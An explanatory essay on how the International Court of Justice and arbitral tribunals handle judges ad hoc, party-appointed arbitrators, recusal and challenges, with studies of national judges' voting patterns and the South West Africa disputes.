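# Judges ad hoc, party-appointed arbitrators and recusal in international tribunals, and what an AI risk assessment body could borrow

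## Why international tribunals seat people with ties to the parties

International courts and arbitral tribunals settle disputes between states, and sometimes between a state and a foreign company. Many of them seat people with ties to one of the parties. At the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, a judge who is a citizen of a state in the case (a national judge) normally hears the case and votes. A state with no citizen on the court may choose someone to sit for that one case (a judge ad hoc). In arbitration, each side usually picks one of the arbitrators. Domestic courts don't let a plaintiff choose a judge. International tribunals accept such ties but counterbalance them with a member or majority unconnected to either side, rules under which members with a conflict of interest withdraw (recusal), and procedures for parties to request a member's removal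 (a challenge).

Seating people with ties to the parties strains the old maxim that no one may judge their own case. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, invoked the maxim on 21 November 1925 in an advisory opinion reported as *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1929). The Council of the League of Nations had to fix the border between Turkey and Iraq, and Britain was the other interested power. The Council normally acted by unanimity, which would have given Britain and Turkey a veto each. The judges advised that the two countries' votes should not count towards unanimity, citing the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

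Valentin Jeutner, a law lecturer at Lund University, criticizes that step in Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (2019). He argues that the maxim protects the impartiality of judges, whereas the Council's members were political representatives handling a political dispute. If the maxim applied in politics, no state affected by a measure could ever vote on it. He also notes that four of the court's ten judges came from countries that had fought alongside or assisted Turkey's enemies only a few years before. A strict version of the maxim would have disqualified some of the judges.

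States have never fully accepted the maxim for their own disputes, mainly because a state, unlike a private person, can't be taken to court without its consent. Under Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court, jurisdiction rests on the parties' agreement, which they may give for one case, in a treaty or in a general declaration. If a state files a case against another that has not yet agreed, Article 38 of the Court's *Rules of Court* (1978) requires the Court to forward the application and take no further action until the other state consents. The Republic of the Congo filed such an application against France in December 2002. France agreed the following April, when the rule was nearly twenty-five years old, and an older handbook of the Court describes this as the first time any state had done so.

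A government that can refuse to take part in a case can bargain over who judges it. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century arbitrations, states named some of the decision-makers themselves. According to *The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation* (2021), the drafters of the statute for the first standing court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, kept this feature after some debate, and the drafters of the present Statute of the International Court of Justice left it almost unchanged.

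A second, less often mentioned reason is that most leading international lawyers have worked for governments. Hernández (2012), in *Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice*, counted seven former diplomats or foreign ministry officials among the fifteen judges then sitting. All fifteen had at some point represented a government, pleaded for it, advised it or led its delegation, so a rule against past government service would have disqualified them all. Hernández also points out that closeness to a question may contaminate a person's judgement or may be the source of their expertise, so judges who knew nothing of a dispute would not necessarily be better.

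### Standing courts and tribunals formed for one dispute

The Court is a standing body of fifteen judges, no two of the same nationality, who serve renewable nine-year terms. Five seats come up for election every three years. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. The permanent members of the Council have no veto. In the first round of the election on 3 November 2026, Phoebe Okowa of Kenya, a sitting judge, won 117 votes in the Assembly but only six in the Council, two short of what she needed (EJIL: Talk!, *The 2026 ICJ Election*, 2026). Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez of Ecuador had nine votes in the Council but only 73 in the Assembly, so neither could take the fifth seat. Okowa eventually kept her place, and EJIL: Talk!'s *First Among Equals* (2026) lists her among the five winners.

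Article 2 of the Statute calls for independent judges "elected regardless of their nationality". Under Article 9, however, electors should also see that the bench as a whole represents the main forms of civilization and the principal legal systems, and in practice states share out the seats by region. Giorgetti (2015), in *The Challenge and Recusal of Judges of the International Court of Justice*, finds it peculiar that judges are elected partly because of their nationality, must then set it aside, and see it matter again when their own state has a case. Hernández cites interview research in which one judge of the Court said he sometimes felt like an "ambassador" of his state.

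An arbitral tribunal is formed for one dispute and dissolves after its award. It usually has three members. The claimant picks one, the respondent picks another, and the parties or their two appointees agree on a neutral presiding arbitrator. If they cannot agree, an outside person or institution, called an appointing authority, fills the seat. A party-appointed arbitrator owes both sides the same impartiality as the presiding arbitrator does and does not represent the party that made the appointment.

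One partial member can do much more harm on a small tribunal than on a large one. On a full bench of fifteen, a state needs eight votes, so a loyal national judge supplies one-eighth of a majority. On a tribunal of three, a loyal appointee supplies half of the majority, and the side that appointed them needs to persuade only one more arbitrator. Even when both states in a case have a judge on the full bench, whether national or ad hoc, at least thirteen neutral members sit with them.

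Arbitrators can also look for conflicts before they accept an appointment, because they already know the parties and the dispute. Judges of a standing court, as Giorgetti notes, cannot know when they are elected which cases will arrive in the next nine years, and a conflict may surface long after they take office.

### Independence, impartiality and the appearance of bias

Independence is freedom from ties or outside control that could influence a decision. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh left the Court at the end of 2011 after he was appointed prime minister of Jordan. If he had held both posts, he would have lacked independence, however fair he was. To prevent such conflicts, Article 16 of the Statute bars judges from exercising any political or administrative function. Other provisions protect them from pressure, including a ban on cutting their pay during a term. Renewable terms weaken independence,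 because a judge who wants to stay needs the votes of states that may appear before the Court. Partly for this reason, Hersch Lauterpacht, who later became a judge of the Court, proposed a single fifteen-year term.

Impartiality is the absence of bias or prejudgment in the decision-maker's mind. A retired professor who has no link to either government but made up her mind before reading the pleadings would be independent but not impartial.

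Actual bias is partiality that someone can prove, for example with a letter in which a judge told a friend before the hearing that one state would lose whatever its lawyers argued. Such evidence rarely turns up, and the Court deliberates in secret, so a system that required proof would almost never remove anyone.

Many tribunals therefore also consider the appearance of bias, meaning whether a reasonable outsider would suspect it. In 1954 the Court had to advise on judgments of the UN Administrative Tribunal, whose president was Suzanne Bastid. Her father, Judge Jules Basdevant, stepped aside without anyone needing to show that he would have favoured her tribunal.

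The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated these ideas more exactly in its *Furundžija* judgment of July 2000, which Hernández discusses alongside the Court's practice. The defendant objected to Judge Florence Mumba because she had belonged to the UN Commission on the Status of Women and, he said, had used his trial to promote its agenda. The appeal judges rejected the objection but set out a general test. A judge must be disqualified if actual bias exists. Disqualification is also automatic if the judge is a party, has a financial stake in the outcome, or is involved with one side in a cause that the ruling would advance. In all other situations, the test is whether the circumstances would lead "a reasonable observer, properly informed, to reasonably apprehend bias". Because the observer must be "properly informed", the test excludes suspicions that rest on ignorance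 of the facts or of how judges operate.

The International Court of Justice has never adopted a test in those terms. Hernández finds that its standards are rather formal and that it mostly equates impartiality with freedom from outside influence and equal treatment of the parties. But three judges of its predecessor, Moore, Loder and Anzilotti, knew that the problem isn't limited to instructions from a government. They warned in 1927 that among the influences on men "none is more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than national bias. Judges may struggle to notice a subtle bias in themselves, which is a problem for a court that leaves the first decision on a conflict to the judge who has it.

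### The Court's rules on conflicts

Article 20 of the ICJ Statute requires every judge to make a solemn declaration in open court. Under the Rules of Court, all judges, including judges ad hoc, promise to act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously". The declaration is a public commitment, but it provides no way to check whether judges keep it.

Article 17 bars a judge from deciding a case in which he or she has previously taken part as agent, counsel or advocate for a party, as a member of a court or commission of enquiry, "or in any other capacity". The rule depends on what the judge did before, so the Court can apply it without finding bias. Judge Christopher Weeramantry did not sit in Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining because he had chaired a commission of enquiry into matters that might be relevant to it. Judge Mohammed Bedjaoui did not sit in a dispute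 about an arbitral award that he had helped to decide.

The early Court was more relaxed about judges' ties to the parties. Giorgetti recalls that in 1951 Judge Helge Klaestad sat in a fisheries case between Britain and Norway although he had been a member of the Norwegian Supreme Court, and one of that court's decisions featured in the argument. In 1952 the French and American judges sat in a case between their countries over Morocco, although both had been legal advisers to their foreign ministries while diplomats were discussing the matter. The French judge was Basdevant, who withdrew from a case two years later because of his daughter.

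Practice has since become stricter. Of 36 known self-recusals up to 2015, Giorgetti dates 21 to after 2000. But her list includes absences for illness and others with no stated reason. The Court's caseload had also grown, so withdrawals would have increased even if the standard had not changed.

Article 24 covers what Article 17 leaves out. It works in three steps:

1. A judge who considers that for "some special reason" he or she should not take part in a particular case tells the President of the Court.
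2. If the judge stays silent and the President sees such a reason, the President gives the judge notice.
3. If the two disagree, the Court decides.

Just Security's *From Bench to Ballot*, drawing on a standard commentary, interprets a "special reason" as one that is special to the case, but not necessarily of exceptional weight. Family ties qualify, and Basdevant's withdrawal is the usual example. There is almost no public record of the second step. Giorgetti knows of one instance, in the South West Africa litigation of the 1960s, though she allows that the President may have privately prompted some withdrawals that look voluntary.

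Under Article 34 of the Rules, a state that distrusts a judge may write confidentially to the President with facts it believes the Court may not know. Giorgetti found three cases in which a state formally tried to have judges excluded, but the Court has still never granted such a request.

Article 18 governs removal from office, which is much more serious than removal from a case. The Court can dismiss a judge only if all the other members, fourteen on a full bench, agree that he or she no longer fulfils the required conditions. The procedure begins with a written statement of the grounds and the evidence. The judge answers at a private meeting, and the others then confer without the judge, each giving an opinion. The Court has never dismissed anyone. The high threshold protects judges from governments that want to remove them, but it also makes the power nearly unusable against a judge who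 deserves to go.

### No list of conflicts and no outside decision-maker

These texts offer little help to a lawyer who wants to know in advance whether a particular tie disqualifies a judge. They ban political office, outside professions and prior participation, but list no other conflicts, so they do not specify how close a relative must be, how recent a consultancy, or how pointed a public remark. Other courts have more explicit rules. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, excludes a judge whose public statements could objectively damage his or her impartiality. The International Court of Justice has recently filled part of the gap for outside work by barring its judges from commercial and investor-state arbitration and limiting their work in arbitrations between states. According to Just Security, the court's published compilation of decisions on outside activities contains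 nothing on political involvement.

The Court also has no outsider to rule on doubts about a judge, so the other judges make the final decision. In arbitration, the parties can often take a challenge to someone outside the tribunal, although ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, has its own removal test and procedure. The Court's own President sometimes fills that outside role for other tribunals. In 2013, President Peter Tomka, acting as appointing authority, ruled on India's challenge to two arbitrators in a dispute with investors in the company Devas.

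There is a reasonable case for letting the Court decide recusals itself. Giorgetti thinks self-regulation has largely worked, given the standing of the people elected, and a bench of fifteen with a quorum of nine can spare a judge or two without harming the judgment. An outside body would also need its own members, and states would fight over those seats as they do over seats on the Court. But the judges have to rule on a colleague they may sit with for years. The procedure is weakest when the doubt concerns the President, because a worried state must send its confidential letter to the President. Just Security calls for a clear procedure for that situation, and it is hard to see an argument against one.

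The missing list matters more because the Court usually prints only a line or two in its Yearbook when a judge withdraws. If it published reasons each time, the precedents might serve as a code. Hernández notes that when Judge Ronny Abraham stood down from Djibouti's case against France, the judgment referred to him only as "the Member of the Court of French nationality". Scholars often have to guess why a judge stepped aside by comparing the case with the judge's earlier career.

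## Judges ad hoc at the International Court of Justice

When Judge Abraham stood down from Djibouti's case against France, France chose Gilbert Guillaume, a French former president of the Court, to sit in his place as judge ad hoc. The Statute lets any state in a case claim such a seat, but the lawyers who drafted the rule disagreed about whether it belonged in a court.

### The choice in 1920

The Council of the League of Nations asked ten lawyers, the Advisory Committee of Jurists, to design the first standing court. Five came from the great powers and five from smaller ones, according to the 1920 article *Permanent Court of International Justice*. They met 35 times in The Hague between 16 June and 24 July 1920. They could foresee that the bench would often include a citizen of one party to a case and none of the other. They could correct this imbalance by removing the national judge or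 by giving the other party a judge too.

Lord Phillimore, the British member, wanted to add a national judge. According to the minutes discussed in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community* (Kirchmair, 2022), he argued that such judges would protect their states' interests and help the Court with questions that needed specialized knowledge of a legal system. Mineichirō Adachi of Japan added that a national judge could help draft judgments that people in the Far East, with their different traditions, would understand. Some members supported national judges because they thought a court without judges from the great powers would be unworkable, and that the public in a litigating country would reject a judgment if their country had no judge on the bench (Suh, 1969, *Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts*).

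Bernard Loder, who later became the first president of the Permanent Court, replied that letting parties choose judges was arbitration and not justice. He would accept at most assessors, chosen by the parties, who could advise the judges but not vote. Albert de Lapradelle of France asked whether a judge ad hoc could publish a dissent. When Phillimore said yes, de Lapradelle predicted that national judges would always record their disapproval of a judgment against their country. He said that judges in a perfected system would be "not denationalised but super-nationalised" and nobody would care who sat. Because that system did not yet exist, he wanted the lone national judge to withdraw and an assessor to take the seat.

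Phillimore thought assessors impractical. Elihu Root, the American member, said their lower rank would satisfy neither great nor small powers. Others hoped that national judges would sometimes vote against their own countries. The final discussion took place in a closed meeting that left no record. In its report, the Committee admitted that it would be logical for national judges to abstain, and that its court "more nearly resembles a court of arbitration than a national court of justice". It kept national judges anyway, partly so that they could help word judgments to "avoid ruffling national susceptibilities". A telegram in the US State Department's records describes the final draft as the plan of Root and Phillimore with a few changes made for the sake of harmony.

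Loder lost the argument, but in 1927 he and two other judges warned about the power of national bias. *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Schwebel, 1999) quotes their report at the start. The report added that the Statute "frankly recognises and deals with" the problem. The Statute's drafters expected partiality and tried to balance it.

### Article 31 step by step

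Article 31 of today's Statute has six paragraphs:

1. A national judge keeps the right to sit.
2. If one party has a national judge, any other party may choose a judge ad hoc.
3. If no party has a national judge, each may choose a judge ad hoc.
4. The same rules apply in chambers, the smaller panels that hear some cases. The President asks one or two members to make way if necessary.
5. Several parties "in the same interest" count as one party.
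6. Judges ad hoc take part "on terms of complete equality with their colleagues".

A full bench therefore has fifteen, sixteen or seventeen judges. The third paragraph is the hardest to justify as a way to balance the bench, because a bench with no national judge is already balanced. States can agree to keep it that way. Greece and Turkey both declined to appoint anyone in 1928 because they were satisfied that neither had a judge. Under the current Rules of Court, a state can offer to forgo its judge ad hoc if the other side does the same.

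In advisory proceedings, a state's right to choose a judge ad hoc depends on whether the question concerns an existing dispute between states. In 1971, the Court refused South Africa a judge ad hoc in the proceedings on Namibia.

A judge ad hoc need not be a citizen of the appointing state. The Statute prefers people who have been candidates for election to the Court, and national groups often nominate foreigners as candidates, since each group may nominate up to four people but no more than two of its own nationality. Suh found that no state chose a foreigner in a contentious case before the Permanent Court of International Justice, but found nine instances at the present Court by 1967. For example, Albania chose a Czechoslovak and Liechtenstein chose a Swiss.

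This freedom can put several judges of the same nationality on one bench, although the Statute forbids two elected judges from sharing a nationality. Three French citizens sat in Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates in 2018, one as an elected judge and two as the judges ad hoc. Two Americans and two Russians sat in a 2016 judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia.

Brower and Lando (2020), in *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, count only two cases in which the Court found states to be "in the same interest" under Article 31. Ethiopia and Liberia shared a judge ad hoc against South Africa, and Denmark and the Netherlands shared one against Germany. In 1973 the Court used similar reasoning to deny Germany a judge ad hoc in its fisheries case against Iceland, because Britain had brought a parallel case and a British judge was already on the bench.

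The rule limits how many judges a group of allies may add, but it does not remove elected judges from those allies. In 1999 Yugoslavia brought separate cases against ten NATO states over the bombing campaign. Five of them already had judges on the Court, and four others chose judges ad hoc. Yugoslavia's judge ad hoc, Milenko Kreća, argued that equality would entitle Yugoslavia to five judges ad hoc. In 2004 the Court excluded the respondents' judges ad hoc from the next phase, citing the presence of British, Dutch and French judges on the bench, but gave no further explanation. Article 31 was written for a dispute between two states and works poorly when there are ten on one side.

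### Limits on outside work

Judges ad hoc have the same vote as the other judges but face fewer restrictions. Article 31(6) requires them to be properly qualified, make the solemn declaration and stay out of disputes in which they previously took part. It does not extend to them the bans on other professional work and on acting as counsel in any case. The omission makes sense because few people would give up a career for one dispute, but it allowed a lawyer to deliberate with the judges in one case while pleading before them in another.

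In 2002 the Court responded with two Practice Directions, which are instructions to the states that use it. Practice Direction VII asks states not to choose a judge ad hoc who is acting as agent, counsel or advocate in another case before the Court, or has done so in the previous three years. It also asks them not to hire as counsel anyone who is sitting as judge ad hoc in another case. Practice Direction VIII asks states not to hire as agent, counsel or advocate anyone who was a judge, judge ad hoc or senior official of the Court in the previous three years.

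Neither direction covers work at other tribunals, so neither prevents a judge ad hoc from also serving on one. In 2020, for example, Brower and Lando's article listed Charles Brower as a judge ad hoc at the Court, a judge of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and an arbitrator at a London barristers' chambers.

Elected judges used to take arbitration work as well, which critics called "moonlighting". The Court's President, Abdulqawi Yusuf, announced the ban on commercial and investor-state work to the UN General Assembly on 25 October 2018. Judges may still join an arbitration between states in exceptional circumstances, but only one at a time and with the Court's permission. They must also refuse an appointment from any state with a case pending before the Court, even if the two disputes are unrelated. This addresses the worry that a judge could be paid by a state in one forum while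 ruling on its claims in another. The restrictions apply only to elected judges, so judges ad hoc may still take such work.

### How national judges and judges ad hoc have voted

Suh studied 203 votes by elected national judges and judges ad hoc at both courts from 1922 to August 1967. Judges ad hoc supported the state that appointed them in 108 of 119 votes, about 91%. Elected national judges supported their own state about 70% of the time.

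Individual judges varied widely around those averages. Lord McNair, the elected British judge, cast fifteen votes in British cases, and only four were dissents from a majority that had gone against Britain. José Joaquín Caicedo Castilla, Colombia's judge ad hoc in its asylum dispute with Peru, cast eight votes, five of them dissents in Colombia's favour. Some elected judges dissented even when the Court ruled for their own country, as Dionisio Anzilotti of Italy did in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, which Italy and its fellow claimants won.

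In 2005, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo published a study, which Kirchmair examines closely, with the comparison group that Suh's lacked. Of 104 cases filed between 1946 and 1 March 2004, they used the 76 in which the Court had voted on a substantive question. They recorded one overall vote per judge in each case, for the applicant or the respondent, because counting every issue separately would give trivial points too much weight. They counted a dissent as a vote for the applicant if the judge dissented because the majority had given the applicant too little. They compared judges who had a tie to a party with judges who had none. If nationality made no difference, both groups should have supported a given state about equally often.

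Judges with no tie to either party voted for the applicant 50.7% of the time. Judges with a tie to the applicant did so in 72 of 81 votes (88.9%), and judges with a tie to the respondent voted for the respondent in 71 of 79 (89.9%). The pattern held in regressions that also controlled for similarities between the judge's country and the parties.

Xuechan Ma and Shuai Guo continued the series for 2005 to 2016, and Kirchmair cites their results as very similar. In eighteen cases with substantive votes, 29 of 33 judges ad hoc sided with the state that had appointed them. The other four joined unanimous decisions against their appointing states (France, Ukraine, Nicaragua and Burkina Faso). Guillaume, for example, joined the finding that France had breached its treaty with Djibouti. No judge ad hoc in the sample voted against the appointing state when the other judges were divided. Judges ad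 hoc have since done so on individual points. Aharon Barak, appointed by Israel, voted for two of the measures ordered against Israel in January 2024.

In another 2005 study, Adam Smith looked at nearly all of the contentious cases up to 2000 and argued, more optimistically, that critics had exaggerated judicial nationalism. His figures for judges ad hoc, however, are almost the same as those in the other studies.

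| Study | Period | Judges ad hoc who supported the appointing state | Elected national judges who supported their own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh | 1922–1967 | 108 of 119 (91%) | about 70% |
| Smith | to 2000 | 89% | 70% |
| Posner and de Figueiredo | 1946–2004 | 94 of 104 (90%) | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| Ma and Guo | 2005–2016 | 29 of 33 (88%) | 2 of 2 |

The studies agree on judges ad hoc but disagree on elected national judges, for whom the figure is either 70% or 88%. Differences in how the studies counted votes probably explain part of the gap. Smith included votes on procedure and preliminary measures, where a judge has less reason to vote differently from colleagues, while Posner and de Figueiredo counted only the main result of each case. Posner and de Figueiredo's figure also rests on only 56 votes.

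### What the figures cannot show

Smith objected that a judge may side with a state because the state is right. That may be true in any one case, but it does not explain the pattern. If states with a judge on the bench were right more often, the other judges would also vote for them more often, but those judges' votes split almost evenly.

Selection is a better explanation, at least for judges ad hoc. A state chooses its judge after the dispute has begun, and its lawyers can read everything the candidates have published. If the case turns on whether a treaty covers the seabed, the state can look for a professor who has argued for twenty years that it does. She might vote for the state out of conviction, as she would have if the other side had appointed her. Nicolas Valticos, who served as a judge ad hoc, wrote that judges ad hoc accept an appointment only if they broadly share the government's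 views. One would expect careful selection to produce a 90% rate of support even if no judge ad hoc felt any loyalty.

Selection explains less about elected national judges, because states nominate them years in advance, usually without knowing which disputes will follow. If the 88% figure is right, it must have another cause, such as shared legal training, sympathy for a familiar position or hope of renomination. Thomas Buergenthal, a former American judge of the Court, suspected that judges who want another term feel pressure when their own state has a case. Kirchmair also repeats the story of an international judge who received a call from the office of a large country's president with instructions on how to rule, "combined with a blackmail". The judge refused. As Posner and de Figueiredo say, voting records cannot distinguish between these causes.

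The coding raises problems too. Many cases concern boundaries, and the Court often draws a line between the two claims. Ma and Guo treat the unanimous Black Sea judgment of 2009 as a win for Romania, and so count Ukraine's judge ad hoc as one of the four who voted against the state that appointed them, although Romania did not get the line it had asked for either. Burkina Faso and Niger submitted their dispute jointly, so the label "applicant" is rather arbitrary in that case.

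Rosalyn Higgins, then a judge of the Court and later its President, rejected the whole method. She questioned the data and the model, and argued that nobody can find bias in a vote without studying the substance of the case. She wrote elsewhere that only the judges in the deliberation room know who held which view and why. She is right that a vote count is weak evidence about any particular judge. But her objection does not explain a gap of nearly forty percentage points between judges with and without ties who heard the same arguments in the same cases. Her point about deliberation may also weaken her case, since a judge ad hoc might sway colleagues before the vote, and the data would not show that influence.

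The "neutral" votes may also be partly biased. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges without a direct tie tended to favour states that resembled their own in wealth, culture and political system. Ma and Guo found no such effect for wealth or democracy in the later period, and weaker evidence of one for language. Kirchmair points out that judges could side with democracies more often simply because autocracies break international law more.

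### The arithmetic of opposed partisans

In the worst case, judges with ties always vote for their side. If each neutral judge is equally likely to vote either way, the partisan judges' effect on the outcome depends on how many of them sit and whether they oppose each other.

With fifteen neutral judges, each side wins half the time. Now replace one of them with a partisan. That side needs eight votes and already has one, so it wins if at least seven of the fourteen neutral judges agree. The probability is one half plus half the chance of an exact 7–7 split:

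1/2 + 1/2 × (3,432 / 16,384) ≈ 0.605

Fourteen judges can vote in 16,384 ways, and 3,432 of these are seven-seven ties. If every way is equally likely, a fifteenth judge who is loyal to one side raises that side's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

| Bench | Chance that the first side wins outright | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 15 neutral judges | 50% | none |
| 14 neutral judges and one partisan for the first side | 60% | none |
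| 15 neutral judges and two opposed partisans | 50% | none |
| 14 neutral judges and two opposed partisans | 40% | 21% |

The votes of two opposed partisans cancel out, as the drafters hoped. But when one is an elected judge and the other is a judge ad hoc, the bench has sixteen members and can tie. In this model, it ties about 21% of the time, and the President then has a casting vote. If the President is a national of one of the parties, someone else presides over that case under Article 32 of the Rules of Court, which prevents a national judge from voting twice.

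Judges hear the same arguments, and one side often has the better case, so coin flips are a poor model of their votes. If each neutral judge has a 70% chance of favouring the stronger side, the chance of a tie on a bench of sixteen falls to about 6%. A lone partisan for the weaker side then raises that side's chance of winning from about 5% to 9%. Partisans therefore matter most in close cases, which are also when a losing state is most likely to suspect them.

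In the *Lotus* case of 1927, over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the judges split 6–6 and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The French judge and Turkey's judge ad hoc voted on opposite sides, so the other ten judges were evenly divided. The vote was also tied, 7–7, in the South West Africa judgment of 1966.

Suh also lists close decisions in which the parties' judges opposed each other. In the *Free Zones* case of 1932, Switzerland prevailed over France by 6–5, with the Swiss judge in the majority and France's judge ad hoc in dissent. Switzerland would still have won, 5–4, if neither judge had voted, but the result would have been a tie if only the Swiss judge had been absent.

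A 1931 case shows the danger of having unequal numbers of judges from each side. The old Court advised by 8–7 that a planned customs union between Germany and Austria was incompatible with Austria's obligations. France and Italy opposed the union, and both had judges in the majority, while the German judge dissented. Without those three votes, the result would have been 6–6. Nobody can know whether nationality determined any of the three votes, and Anzilotti, the Italian judge, had ruled against his country before. But the "same interest" rule did not correct the two-to-one imbalance among the elected judges.

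### Should a judge ad hoc have a vote?

Defenders of the institution rely heavily on Phillimore's argument about knowledge. Elihu Lauterpacht, Bosnia's judge ad hoc in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, gave a careful version of it in 1993, when he wrote that a judge ad hoc should make sure the Court fully considers every relevant argument of the appointing state, whether or not the Court accepts it. His father, Hersch Lauterpacht, had dismissed the claim that a court needs national judges to understand a party's views, complaining that people repeated it "with melancholy frequency". Elihu later said that many people assume judges ad hoc will favour the state that appointed them or feel strong emotional pressure to do so, and that he feared they were correct.

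Schwebel, a former president of the Court and for many years its American member, offers an example from his own experience of the insight a national judge can bring. In the 1986 case that Nicaragua brought over American support for the contra rebels, the evidence included findings by the US Congress that Nicaragua was arming guerrillas in El Salvador. The Democratic majority opposed President Reagan's policy on Nicaragua but agreed with him on that point. Schwebel thought the Court had given the findings no weight, perhaps because it did not understand what they meant in American politics. Yet Nicaragua had introduced the evidence, and American lawyers could have explained it if their government had not boycotted that stage of the case. Schwebel also failed to persuade the majority, and his reading favoured the United States.

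Brower and Lando argue instead that judges ad hoc improve the Court's reputation for impartiality because states increasingly choose people with a reputation to protect. Many are former elected judges, and some judges ad hoc have later won election to the Court. Yusuf, Mohamed Bennouna and Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor all did so within three years of the end of a case in which they had sat ad hoc. Experienced judges may well be more willing to disappoint a government, but a judge ad hoc who hopes for election needs the support of governments, including the one that appointed him.

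The critics include several members of the Court. Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote in 1990 that he could hardly think of a concept of judicial independence that would allow parties to name judges for a particular case. Buergenthal thought the choice of foreigners showed that the usual justifications were not the real reasons for the appointments. A state that appoints a distinguished foreigner is not seeking help with its national law, which rarely matters at the Court anyway, and its lawyers are there to explain its arguments. Judges ad hoc also rarely, if ever, join the committees that draft judgments, so they have little opportunity to soften the wording, as the 1920 Committee imagined they would. *The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation* compares these justifications with data on who judges ad hoc are and what they do, and finds only limited support for them. It suggests that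 the role is a historical anomaly that litigants still value, perhaps only as a symbol.

If the point is to make sure the Court understands a party, a judge ad hoc could do that without voting. Martin Kuijer, who studied votes at the Court in the 1990s, proposed this arrangement, which resembles Loder's assessors. The usual reply is that judges listen more carefully to a colleague whose vote they might need. That may be true on a panel of three, but on a bench of sixteen or seventeen, the others seldom need the vote of a judge whose position they can predict.

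A more serious difficulty is that if only the judge ad hoc loses the vote, the elected national judge on the other side becomes the only partisan voter, and that side has a 60% chance of winning in the coin-flip model. A non-voting judge ad hoc is fair only if the national judge also gives up the vote or if neither side has a national judge. De Lapradelle saw this in 1920, so he wanted the national judge to withdraw.

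Kuijer also proposed a smaller reform, in which each state would file a list of three possible judges ad hoc before any dispute arose, and the Court's Registry would call the first one available. The state could still choose someone sympathetic to its general outlook, but it could no longer pick a judge for her known views on the question in the case.

Kirchmair wants national judges to withdraw voluntarily under Article 24, which covers recusal for a "special reason". In his view the other side would then have no right to a judge ad hoc, so neither judge would sit and the Statute would not have to change. He cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, where many judges stood aside from cases against their own countries before new rules in 2010 made this compulsory in cases that began with an individual's complaint.

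Kirchmair's reading of the Statute is hard to accept. Under Article 31, national judges keep their right to sit, and the third paragraph lets both parties choose judges when neither has a national on the bench. When Abraham withdrew, France replaced him with Guillaume. Kirchmair answers that a withdrawal because of nationality is different, but a state that has just lost its elected judge would have good reason to argue otherwise. If it won, the Court would have fourteen neutral judges and two judges ad hoc, the combination most likely to produce a tie.

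## Former diplomats on the bench: South West Africa, Namibia and the Wall

Elected judges can have ties that no judge ad hoc balances. Many worked as diplomats before joining the Court, and a few had argued publicly about a dispute that later came before them. Governments have formally objected to such judges in three cases. South Africa objected in two cases about its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, and Israel objected in one about the wall it was building in occupied Palestinian territory. The Court let every challenged judge sit. In the first case, however, another judge stayed away after private talks with the Court's President, and his absence may have changed the result.

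### South West Africa and the absence of Zafrulla Khan

South Africa had governed South West Africa, a former German colony, since 1920 under a League of Nations mandate. The mandate required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' well-being and allowed other League members to take disputes about the mandate to the Permanent Court. After the League dissolved, South Africa resisted United Nations supervision and applied apartheid in the territory. Ethiopia and Liberia, two former League members, sued South Africa in November 1960.

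Ethiopia and Liberia had to share a judge ad hoc and first chose Muhammad Zafrulla Khan. He had spent seven years as Pakistan's foreign minister and another seven as a judge of the Court, and he was now Pakistan's delegate to the UN. Kattan (2014), in *Decolonizing the International Court of Justice*, reconstructs what happened next, partly from an unpublished manuscript by Percy Spender, the Australian judge who later became President. The President in 1962, Bohdan Winiarski, wrote to Zafrulla about possible difficulties. He pointed to statements that another member of Pakistan's delegation had made in a UN committee the previous December. He also mentioned Benegal Rau, an Indian judge who had stayed out of the *Anglo-Iranian Oil* case because he had represented India when the Security Council discussed the dispute. In May 1962 the two countries withdrew Zafrulla's name. Kattan found no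 sign that South Africa had objected to him.

That December the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. Zafrulla was elected to the Court the following year, with South Africa's vote, so the question of whether he could sit in the case came up again. Spender, by then President, told him there was a "special reason", the phrase in Article 24, why he should not.

The judges discussed the matter at a private meeting, which Spender and Zafrulla remembered differently. In Spender's account, Zafrulla put his side, answered questions and left the room. Zafrulla recalled making only a brief statement, and said he had felt "in the dark" about the procedure and did not know what the special reason was. Spender claimed that most of the judges were against Zafrulla sitting. The Court never took a formal decision, and Zafrulla stayed away.

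South Africa applied to exclude Judge Luis Padilla Nervo, a former Mexican foreign minister. He had been vice-president of the UN's Trusteeship Council and had spoken at the UN on South Africa's dispute over the territory. The judges heard both sides in closed hearings in March 1965. The International Court of Justice's *South West Africa, Order of 18 March 1965* (1965) rejected the application by eight votes to six, without giving reasons or naming Padilla Nervo. Both judges ad hoc took part, so South Africa's own appointee voted on its application.

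Kattan concludes from this vote that Spender was dishonest with Zafrulla. Padilla Nervo had been more directly involved in the dispute than Zafrulla, so a majority that accepted Padilla Nervo would be very unlikely to have rejected Zafrulla.

That goes further than the evidence. Ethiopia and Liberia had once picked Zafrulla as their judge in this very case, and a judge could reasonably accept a former delegate on the bench but object to someone a party had chosen as its judge. Giorgio Gaja, who had been Nicaragua's judge ad hoc against Colombia, withdrew from the same case after he became an elected judge. Gaja had already sat in it, though, whereas Zafrulla lost his designation before the first judgment. A better complaint is that the Court should have settled the disagreement between Spender and Zafrulla under Article 24, but Spender seems to have relied on persuasion.

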